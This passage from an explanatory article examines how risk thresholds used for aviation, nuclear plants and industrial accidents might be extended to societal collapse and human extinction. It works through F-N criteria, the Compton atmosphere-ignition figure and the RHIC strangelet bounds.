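# The Acceptable Probability of Societal Collapse as a Threshold for Existential-Risk Policy

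## What does it mean to set an acceptable probability of collapse?

A risk threshold is the probability of a given harm over a given period above which someone judges the risk unacceptable. Safety regulators have used such thresholds for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), asks aircraft makers to show that any failure likely to destroy a plane has a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), sets the threshold for an accident that kills 100 or more people at 1 in 100,000 a year for each nuclear site. Buildings, bridges, dams, rocket launches and carcinogens also have numerical limits, many of which appear in *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong.

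Hardly any official body has stated a comparable figure for the collapse of civilisation. Some governments list hazards that might cause one. Switzerland's national risk assessment covers artificial intelligence, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions, according to *What could go wrong?*, a post in an online literature review on societal collapse. But listing hazards doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The companies that build the most capable AI systems usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards, rather than on limits to the likelihood and severity of harm, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) urged one developer to state the maximum risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

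### Which harm

Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting and large loss of population, institutions and economic complexity across a society. In debates about existential risk, the society is usually the global one, and it may or may not recover. Definitions vary. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define collapse as a large and persistent decline in the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain contemporary global civilisation. Their definition does not include population loss or a numerical cut-off. A regulator who adopted it would have to identify the functions that matter, measure their loss and decide what counts as recovery.

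A global catastrophe is a disaster that causes very large harm worldwide. Writers often define it by a minimum death toll, but the minimum varies widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites a proposal by Bostrom and Ćirković that sets the minimum at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Other writers set it at a tenth of humanity, which is now about 800 million people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions, so it meets the first definition but falls well short of the second.

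Even extinction, which looks like the clearest endpoint, needs careful definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the harm must be premature extinction. She adds that it might be no loss if a successor species with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being replaced us. Existential catastrophe is a broader category, covering human extinction and any collapse or other loss of prospects from which humanity never recovers. One of Greaves's examples is a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges.

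The word "never" makes a threshold hard to set. Survivors of a collapse could count the dead, but they might not know for centuries whether society would recover. Partly for this reason, Greaves leans towards defining existential catastrophe by the expected loss of value, given the evidence, rather than by the loss that eventually happens.

Recovery is also what connects a limit on collapse to a limit on existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of reaching an existential outcome by way of a civilisation-scale catastrophe as

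$$p_{\text{cat}} \times (1 - Q_{\text{cat}})$$

where $p_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability of the catastrophe and $Q_{\text{cat}}$ is the probability, once it has happened, of still avoiding every permanent endpoint. Suppose the chance of collapse this century is 2%. Someone who gives humanity a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards gets an existential risk of 0.1% by this route; someone who thinks the odds are even gets 1%. A cap of 0.5% on existential catastrophe would pass the first person's world and fail the second's, although the two agree completely about the probability of collapse. The formula also omits existential outcomes that arrive without any preceding catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control over the future.

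Published probabilities do not all refer to the same outcome. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard et al.) found that some studies assess extinction, others assess global catastrophe or civilisational collapse, and others specify no severity. Comparing a figure from the last group with a threshold for extinction would be meaningless.

### Which period and which source

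The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, stated in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) that a risk has at least two components, a probability and a specified event, and that the event must belong to a specified period or situation. A figure of 1% is therefore incomplete on its own, since a 1% risk of collapse per year is much greater than a 1% risk per century.

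Converting between them is simple if the yearly probability $p$ stays constant and each year is independent of the last. The chance of getting through one year is then $1 - p$, and the chance of getting through a hundred is $(1 - p)^{100}$. The probability of at least one disaster in the century is what remains:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{100}$$

Going the other way, $p = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/100}$.

| Risk per year | Risk per century |
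|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 0.18% (about 1 in 550) | 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |

Multiplying a small annual risk by 100 gives a close enough estimate of the risk over a century, but this method overstates larger risks. At 1% a year, it gives 100%, while the actual figure is 63%. The one-in-six row matches the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance of an existential catastrophe this century.

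Assuming a constant annual risk is convenient but probably inaccurate for a new technology. If most of Ord's one-in-six risk falls within a few decades, the annual risk in the worst years is far higher than the 0.18% average. Whether a risk is acceptable can therefore depend on the period the cap covers. A project with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in one year, and none afterwards, would meet a cap of 1% a century but exceed a cap of 1 in 10,000 a year by a factor of fifty.

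Units can mislead in the same way. If a plane flew all 8,760 hours of the year, a failure that just met the aviation figure of one in a billion per flight-hour would pose a risk of about 1 in 114,000 a year. That is only slightly stricter than 1 in 100,000 a year, though it looks ten thousand times stricter when stated per hour. The FAA also applies the figure to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, so the total risk for the aircraft is higher.

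A threshold for collapse could cover one AI model, one country's arsenal, all nuclear weapons or every cause at once. In 1988 HSE suggested tolerating one considerable accident per 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant, partly because governments approve plants one at a time. A limit per plant is easier to enforce, but it lets the total risk grow with the number of plants. Thirty-five plants, each with a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, have a combined risk of about 1 in 2,900 a year. Ord's estimate covers every cause, so comparing it with a limit for a single reactor requires allowing for that difference.

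Setting a threshold also requires choosing between total risk and marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when AI developers measure each new model against shifting baselines, such as their competitors' latest models, absolute risk may rise undetected.

### Estimates, bounds and thresholds

A risk estimate is a judgment of how likely a harm is, and a risk bound is a claim that its probability is no higher than some figure. A threshold is how likely the harm may be before somebody ought to stop. People have confused the three in practice.

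Around 2000, a group of physicists examined whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, could trigger a catastrophe that would destroy the Earth. They published upper bounds on the probability and described them in reassuring terms, but removed the reassurances after criticism from the physicist Adrian Kent. In the revised version, quoted by Johnson (2016) in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, they say they are not attempting to decide what upper limit would be acceptable. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, noted that the published discussions of these bounds, and of those from a second group, never compared them with the criteria in force for other hazardous activities. Even if the bounds were correct, they could not show that running the collider was acceptable without a threshold to compare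 them with.

An upper bound on the risk of collapse may not show whether the risk is acceptable. If the limit is 1 in a million a year, a sound upper bound of 1 in 10 million is enough to show that the risk is within it, even though the exact risk is unknown. But with a bound of 1 in 10,000, the true risk could be anywhere from zero to a hundred times the limit, so the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. In aviation the applicant does, and the FAA generally regards a calculation alone as insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the inputs are uncertain. Estimates for collapse are much less reliable than estimates for aircraft systems, so the burden of proof would matter more for collapse.

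### Unacceptable, tolerable, broadly acceptable

British regulators divide risks with two lines instead of a single threshold. A risk above the upper line is unacceptable, barring exceptional circumstances. A risk below the lower line is broadly acceptable, and the regulator will not usually put effort into reducing it further. A risk between the lines is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The scheme goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* applies the same three regions to industrial sites that handle dangerous substances. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the framework's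 principles.

ALARP is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling, an operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may stop only when the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the gain. The courts have never specified how large the disproportion must be. ONR starts from evidence given to the Sizewell inquiry, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks. At that factor, an operator would have to spend up to £10 million on a measure that averts £1 million of expected harm, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test would require no more than £1 million.

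The duty to reduce risk is legally binding in all three bands, but most of the numerical lines are guidance for ONR's inspectors. An activity that crosses the upper line does not always have to stop. Closing some stores of nuclear material would not make them safer, so ONR looks for a plan to reduce their risk as quickly as is practicable. Similarly, existing nuclear arsenals and the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere cannot be prevented by refusing a licence, so a threshold for these dangers can only indicate how urgently to reduce them.

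The lines also differ in whose risk they limit. Individual risk is the chance that the hazard kills a particular person, usually a hypothetical one in the most exposed position, such as at the site boundary. Societal risk is the chance of large-scale harm, including many deaths in one accident, evacuation, contaminated land and food bans. The two differ for a reactor because few people live at the boundary, whereas human extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens.

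This makes it dangerous to borrow a limit designed for individuals. ONR's upper line for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying from an accident at a site. If 8 billion people each ran that risk independently, about 800,000 would die every year. If there were instead a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that all 8 billion died together, each person's risk and the expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number killed) would be the same, but humanity would have about a 1% chance of ending within a century. A limit on individual risk does not distinguish between these cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goals have the same limitation. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* describes a cap on cancer deaths near a plant at 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes, and NRC sets a similar ratio for prompt deaths from accidents. Neither ratio depends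 on how many people would die at once.

### Three senses of "acceptable"

HSE warned in 1992 that "tolerability" does not mean "acceptability". Tolerating a risk means living with it to gain some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands. In ordinary argument, people use "acceptable" for both ideas and for a third.

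A risk may be acceptable because it is negligible. HSE put the lower line for individuals at about 1 in a million a year, on roughly the grounds that a risk of that size does not worry people or change how they behave, given some benefit and proper precautions. A much larger risk may be acceptable because its benefits justify it. A risk may also be acceptable because the people exposed to it have consented, directly or through institutions they recognise. HSE held that the final judgement on nuclear risk belonged to Parliament and the public, not to experts alone, because individuals do not bear such risks voluntarily.

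These can conflict. HSE's example is a dam, which endangers the people living near it and benefits people further away. The benefits may far exceed the expected losses even if no one near the dam has agreed to the risk. HSE also observed that a society can shift risk from people alive now to a later generation, which cannot be asked for its consent.

The main methods for setting a threshold on collapse address different versions of the question. Extrapolation from safety regulation starts from limits that regulators chose by considering both which risks were negligible and which were worth taking. Arguments from duties to present and future people concern how much risk anyone may impose on those who would die or never be born. Cost-benefit models estimate how much risk the benefits would justify. Public surveys come closest to measuring consent, though answering a questionnaire falls short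 of agreeing to be exposed. A model and a survey may therefore give figures that differ a thousandfold even if neither contains a mistake.

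## Can the limits used for industrial accidents be extended to collapse?

Most numerical safety limits started from risks that people were already running. The aviation figure of one in a billion per flight-hour dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, as FAA recounts in its guidance to aircraft makers. Britain's civil aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that all such faults together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total for every aircraft was impractical, so the authority assumed that no aircraft had more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of the allowance:

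$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the same limit, on the grounds that aircraft built under it have been acceptably safe. It does not treat the limit as a target for the accident rate. People who want stricter control of AI often cite this limit, but the aviation scale has no category worse than a crash. The allowed probability falls by a factor of 100 from "major" to "hazardous" failures, and by another factor of 100 from "hazardous" to "catastrophic" ones. A failure that kills two people is already catastrophic, so the same limit applies whether a plane carries 20 people or 500.

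Britain's HSE compared industrial risks with the risks of ordinary life. According to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a person's background risk of death averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, so the lower line for individuals, 1 in a million a year, adds very little. HSE put the upper line at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, on whom others impose the risk. It admits that these upper lines "rarely bite", because they suit the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work. The upper lines are therefore weak evidence of how much risk British society accepts in practice.

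The nuclear regulator, ONR, is revising its version of these limits. The draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps HSE's lines for individuals. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, the draft keeps the upper line of 1 in 100,000 a year and has a lower line of 1 in 10 million a year. ONR consulted on the draft until September and expected to publish the final text in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

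After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the US NRC debated for several years how safe reactors should be. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* reports that in 1986 the commission settled on the 0.1% ratios for prompt and cancer deaths near a plant, reasoning that such a small addition to their risk would give the neighbours no special cause for concern. At the death rates of the time, the ratios came to about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. The NRC added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, and that the goals could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision.

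### F-N criteria

For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators use an F-N criterion, which limits the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people and becomes stricter as N rises. An analyst lists the possible accidents at a site, estimates the frequency and death toll of each, and adds up, for every value of N, the frequencies of all the accidents that would kill at least that many people. Plotted against N, these totals form a curve that slopes downwards. The criterion is a line on the same chart, and the site fails if any part of its curve is above the line.

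The idea of trading frequency against consequence goes back at least to F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority. In 1967 he proposed a reactor criterion that measured consequences by the amount of radioactive iodine released, according to NRC.

The British criterion for accidents with multiple deaths came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of hazardous installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed the reports on their risks, and ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used that judgement to set a general limit for any single major industrial site, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A government advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous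 goods.

That criterion is a single point, and HSE leaves the techniques for extending it to other death tolls to a separate document. The extension matters. Human extinction would also kill 50 or more people, so the criterion taken literally would tolerate a 1 in 5,000 chance of it every year, or about 2% a century. Nobody proposes that. To get a stricter limit for larger disasters, one has to draw a line from the point and choose its slope:

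$$F(N) = F_0 \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{a}$$

Here $F_0$ is the permitted frequency at the starting death toll $N_0$, and $a$ is the slope. With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the expected deaths stay the same. With a slope of 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. Any slope above 1 reflects aversion to large disasters, because 1,000 deaths in one accident then count as worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents.

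Regulators have not agreed on how much extra weight to give large accidents. In 1980, NRC reports, the committee that advises it on reactor safety proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, to give the industry a reason to reduce the potential for catastrophe. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as about 4,000 separate deaths. The numerical goals of 1986 contain no such weighting. Two engineers at the reactor company General Atomic proposed two alternative limits for accidents with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year. Their "balanced" policy would have allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths, and their "emphasized" policy only 0.1.

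From the 1980s, Dutch policy on hazardous installations used a guide value of $0.001/N^2$ a year for accidents that kill ten or more people, where $N$ is the number of deaths. The value is 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million a year for 100 deaths. Local authorities could exceed it if they justified doing so.

### Extending the lines to everyone

The world's population is about 8.2 billion. With a slope of 1, the British criterion gives a limit for an event that kills everyone of

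$$\frac{1}{5{,}000} \times \frac{50}{8.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about 1.2 in a trillion a year. The Dutch rule gives

$$\frac{0.001}{(8.2 \times 10^{9})^2} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-23}$$

The first figure amounts to one extinction in about 820 billion years, roughly sixty times the age of the universe. The second is smaller by a factor of 82 billion. For a collapse that killed a tenth of humanity, the limits would be 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ a year, which still differ by a factor of about 8 billion.

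The Dutch are more cautious about chemical plants, but that explains little of the gap. The table separates the starting point from the slope.

| Starting point | Slope | Yearly limit for 8.2 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| HSE: 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Same | 1.2 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Same | 2 | 7.4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| ONR: 100 deaths at 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Dutch guide value: 10 deaths at 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
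| Same | 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |

For an event that kills everyone, the Dutch limit is 82 billion times stricter than the British one, mainly because its slope is steeper. With the British slope, it would be only 100 times stricter, so the steeper slope accounts for the other nine orders of magnitude. Even the American committee's slope of 1.2 would make the British limit more than forty times stricter. These choices matter much less at the scale of a chemical accident. For 100 deaths, HSE's criterion with a slope of 1 permits 1 in 10,000 a year, ONR's upper line 1 in 100,000 and the Dutch limit 1 in 10 million, which is a thousandfold difference between HSE's limit and the Dutch one.

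The choice of slope is a value judgement that accident records cannot settle. The argument for a slope of 1 is that dying in a disaster is no worse for the victim than dying in an accident that kills no one else. The argument for a steeper slope is that a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy the communities that would otherwise help survivors recover. Neither argument determines a specific value for the slope. HSE acknowledges that comparing such risks may require weights on which there is no general agreement, such as how much weight to give the fear of irreversibly harming future generations.

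Other limits from the same regulators give different answers. Under HSE's lower limit for individuals, a risk of death of 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Applied to extinction, this limit would allow a probability about 800,000 times higher than HSE's F-N criterion does with a slope of 1. Across a whole country, a risk below the individual limit can still kill dozens of people a year. Gas supplies in Britain, for example, caused roughly 38 deaths a year in the late 1990s, in a population of some 57 million.

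NRC's ratio is no easier to extend, because one has to decide which background risk to use. A thousandth of the ordinary risk of accidental death is about 1 in 2 million a year. But the appropriate comparison for extinction might be the risk of natural extinction. If an asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs arrives about once in 100 million years, a thousandth of that risk is 1 in 100 billion a year. The two limits differ by a factor of 50,000. The extended British criterion also cannot serve as a cap on all causes of extinction together, since the asteroid risk alone would be about 8,000 times the limit.

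### What the original limits take for granted

HSE applies its criterion only to major industrial installations and warns that it may not be valid for a flood from a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Since the criterion may not hold even for those accidents, it can't have much authority when extended to the whole of humanity, a death toll more than 100 million times the one at which HSE set the limit.

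Even at chemical sites, the criterion is less strict than it appears. By 2009, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard installations exceeded it. HSE's stated policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. Operators were to make cheap improvements voluntarily and larger ones when old plant was due for replacement. However, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that inspectors should consider the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether the cost of a safety measure is grossly disproportionate. The published figure is one input to that judgement, so an extension that treats it as a strict limit would be stricter than HSE's own practice.

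The limits also assume that someone can refuse permission for the risky activity. Nobody may operate a nuclear installation in Britain without a licence from ONR. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe national nuclear regulators that grant, extend and withdraw licences, while operators have to prove that their plants are safe. The cost of refusal also affects where the limit is set. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a hypothetical resident would run a risk of death above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the upper limit it applies to the public generally. HSE explains that blocking new homes is relatively cheap, whereas making existing developments safer can be very expensive. A limit that assumes refusal is cheap does not carry over to existing nuclear arsenals or past emissions.

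Sabotage is another gap in these limits. The NRC says it left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The numerical standards for nuclear weapons likewise cover accidental detonation but not deliberate use. Several of the most likely routes to collapse, including nuclear war and an engineered pandemic, would involve someone deciding to cause harm.

The limits are also difficult to extend because regulators had already weighed the benefits when they chose them. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies in established high-risk industries commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. Ministers tolerated Canvey Island's risks for the sake of its industry. NRC's advisers compared reactors with coal plants. They thought pollution from coal plants killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion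 kilowatt-hours, and proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output. NRC's final policy also has a general goal that the risks to society from nuclear power should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity.

Extending such a limit in proportion to deaths alone multiplies the harm by 100 million but assumes that the benefits are still those of a single industrial site. A technology that could end poverty or cure most diseases might justify more risk than the extended limit allows, and a frivolous experiment would justify less, yet the same limit would apply to both.

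The line's constant slope is also a problem. On an F-N chart with a slope of 1, a disaster that kills everyone must be only 1% rarer than one that kills 99% of humanity. With a slope of 2, the difference is about 2%. But the 82 million survivors of the smaller disaster might rebuild, so someone who cares chiefly about humanity's future would want the limit to drop sharply at the point where recovery becomes impossible, which no constant slope allows. Adrian Kent instead started from limits on radiation exposure, which raises the question of how to count future lives.

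F-N criteria also count only deaths, whereas collapse means the loss of institutions and economic capacity too. In 1980 the American committee considered limits on the loss of regional resources, such as an important aquifer or rich farmland, but proposed none because nobody had worked out a sound basis for them, according to the NRC. The Fukushima accident in 2011 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes but killed nobody by acute radiation, so a measure that counts only prompt deaths would treat it as almost negligible.

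HSE's framework could also support accepting no risk of human extinction at all. In explaining why costs and benefits alone cannot decide what is tolerable, HSE notes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". An official who put extinction in that category would reject any positive limit, including all the figures above. This position is hard to apply, since almost any large undertaking might raise the chance of extinction by a minute amount, but it has as strong a basis in British safety policy as the figure of 1.2 in a trillion.

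### The argument from inconsistency

These objections show that the extended figures can't serve as thresholds, but they are less effective against a weaker argument that doesn't need a slope. Under ONR's draft, a yearly risk above 1 in 100,000 of 100 or more deaths from one nuclear site is unacceptable. Killing everyone is worse than killing 100 people, so a government that endorses the nuclear limit should also find a similar yearly risk of extinction from a single source unacceptable, unless it can point to a relevant difference. At a constant rate, 1 in 100,000 a year is about 0.1% a century.

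A source of collapse risk may differ from a power station in relevant ways. It might offer much larger benefits, nobody might have the power to stop it, or stopping it might create a greater danger. People can examine each of these claims, and a government that relied on one would at least have to state it. Ord's one-in-six estimate implies an average yearly risk about 180 times the nuclear limit. The comparison is rough because Ord counted every cause, but a few causes make up most of the total, and the number of sources alone cannot explain so large a gap.

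*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also supports explicit limits because they help a society spend its safety resources consistently. If a government spends heavily to prevent a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100 deaths and little to reduce a larger chance of collapse, it could probably save more lives by moving some of the money to preventing collapse. This does not show which of the two spending levels is wrong, since nuclear safety may be too strict. The HSE, ONR and Dutch limits for 100 deaths differ by a factor of 1,000, which suggests that industrial limits are not a precise standard of consistency. That difference is still small compared with the gap between the strictest extended limits and published estimates of existential risk.

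### Rules for planetary hazards

A few rules already address hazards to the whole planet, but none came from extending an F-N line. One concerns rock samples from Mars, which could in principle carry a living organism that spread on Earth, although most scientists think this very unlikely. In 2012 an expert group convened by the European Science Foundation advised that the probability of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle 0.01 micrometres or more across should be below one in a million. That minimum size is smaller than most viruses. Engineers on the joint American and European sample-return project used one in a million as their design target.

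This limit sets an accepted risk for the escape of a particle, not for a catastrophe. For harm to follow, the particle would have to contain something alive that survived on Earth, multiplied and did damage. If the chance of all that were 1 in 1,000, a mission that just met the limit would carry a one-in-a-billion risk of harm, but nobody knows the real figure. Limiting the escape lets engineers work on seals and sterilisation, which they can test, without first agreeing on the odds of dangerous life on Mars. The limit also covers a whole mission, so comparing it with a yearly figure requires converting it first.

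Unlike the limits for industrial accidents, the asteroid thresholds determine when to issue warnings and start planning a response. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and research institutions, issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, through which space agencies coordinate their response, recommends that planning on the ground begin when an object larger than about 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of impact within 20 years. Its members start to plan deflection missions when an object larger than about 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact within 50 years.

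A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Early estimates gave it a diameter of 40 to 90 metres, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilisation. By late January 2025 the estimated chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, and the warning network issued a notification. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. New observations then narrowed the range of possible orbits, and within a week the estimate had fallen below 0.01%.

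The warning network and the space agencies used the 1% threshold to decide when to warn governments and start preparing. They never declared a 1% risk acceptable. Below the threshold they kept observing, which costs little and usually rules out an impact. As a limit on accepted risk, 1% would be lax even by industrial standards. HSE's criterion for accidents with 50 or more deaths permits a probability of about 0.16% over the eight years before the possible impact. The 1% trigger also does not become stricter for larger objects, so anyone who mistook it for a tolerable level of risk would have to accept a 0.9% chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

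## What threshold follows from counting present and future lives?

People with a particular decision to make set the limits for Mars samples and asteroids. Another way to set a limit is to count the people who would die in a catastrophe, or never be born because of it, and work out the highest probability of that loss anyone may impose. The first cases came from physicists who wondered whether their own experiments might destroy the Earth.

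### Compton's three in a million

In 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb exploded in it. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so the heat could in principle start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men decided to continue because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, and they decided to try to quantify the risk.

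Compton's limit became public in 1959, when *The American Weekly* published the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes from her account, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was "slightly less", and the work continued.

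Probably no one made such a calculation. Teller and two colleagues argued in a 1946 report that heated air would lose energy to radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in that report and nothing from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Compton never saw the calculations that settled the matter.

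Bethe explained the figure in two different ways. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible. In 2000, replying to Kent through an intermediary, he suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected Buck's account. Later writers have also misreported the number; Horgan's article gives it as one in three million, about nine times smaller.

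The figure is worthless as an estimate of the danger but still informative as a threshold. It suggests that a senior official regarded a real three-in-a-million chance of ending the world as roughly the most he could accept, in wartime and against an enemy who might get the bomb first. The world had about 2.3 billion people at the time, so the expected deaths at that limit were about 7,000. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with any limit above zero.

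### The Brookhaven collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999 the public became alarmed about it, at first because of worries about black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm these worries, then mentioned that collisions might also produce "strangelets", small lumps of a new stable form of matter. Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story. Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

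A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if five things were true. Strange matter and negatively charged strangelets would both have to be stable. The collider would have to produce such a strangelet, which would have to survive the collisions that slowed it down in ordinary matter and then absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the planet. The published *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physics firmly excludes this. Kent objected to a separate argument from astronomical evidence, which the reviewers and a group at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, had both presented as sufficient without the theory. He did not dispute the conclusion from established physics, and he noted that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right.

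The evidence comes from cosmic rays, which have been striking the Moon with heavy nuclei for 4.5 billion years. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably be gone. The CERN group made a similar argument using the rate at which stars explode. Each group could then set an upper limit on the chance that a collision is dangerous and scale it up to the roughly 200 billion collisions that RHIC would produce in ten years. The results depended heavily on assumptions about how strangelets form and move. The table gives the upper bounds on the risk of rapid destruction of the Earth, and the expected deaths among 6 billion people if the risk equalled each bound.

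| Bound | Probability over ten years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| CERN, main bound | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Brookhaven, intermediate assumptions | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

The Brookhaven figures come from the revised review. They were ten times higher in the first version, which made the most cautious bound 1 in 10,000. The reviewers described even that as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

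Kent later guessed at how they came to write this. Suppose RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth. On the most cautious assumptions, cosmic rays would then have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them all would be about $e^{-10{,}000}$, effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster with overwhelming confidence. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and its chance of survival would be $e^{-1}$, or 37%. An outcome with a 37% chance is unsurprising, so the Moon's survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

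The CERN group made a similar mistake when it wrote that, according to its main bound, RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. That period contains 50 million ten-year runs. At a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per run, the expected number of disasters is one, and the chance of destroying the Earth at some point is about 63%.

The bounds could also fail altogether. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways strangelets with particularly unlucky properties could be dangerous at a collider without leaving any trace in the sky, and the reviewers accepted the possibility in their revision. The chance of an error in a safety argument can be much larger than the risk the argument is meant to bound. Kent's case for a threshold does not depend on such errors, because he took the bounds at face value and asked whether they were low enough.

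### From 120 deaths to a limit

Kent's test for a bound is whether people would go ahead if they knew that the true risk was that high. At the CERN group's main bound, the expected deaths are

$$2 \times 10^{-8} \times 6 \times 10^{9} = 120$$

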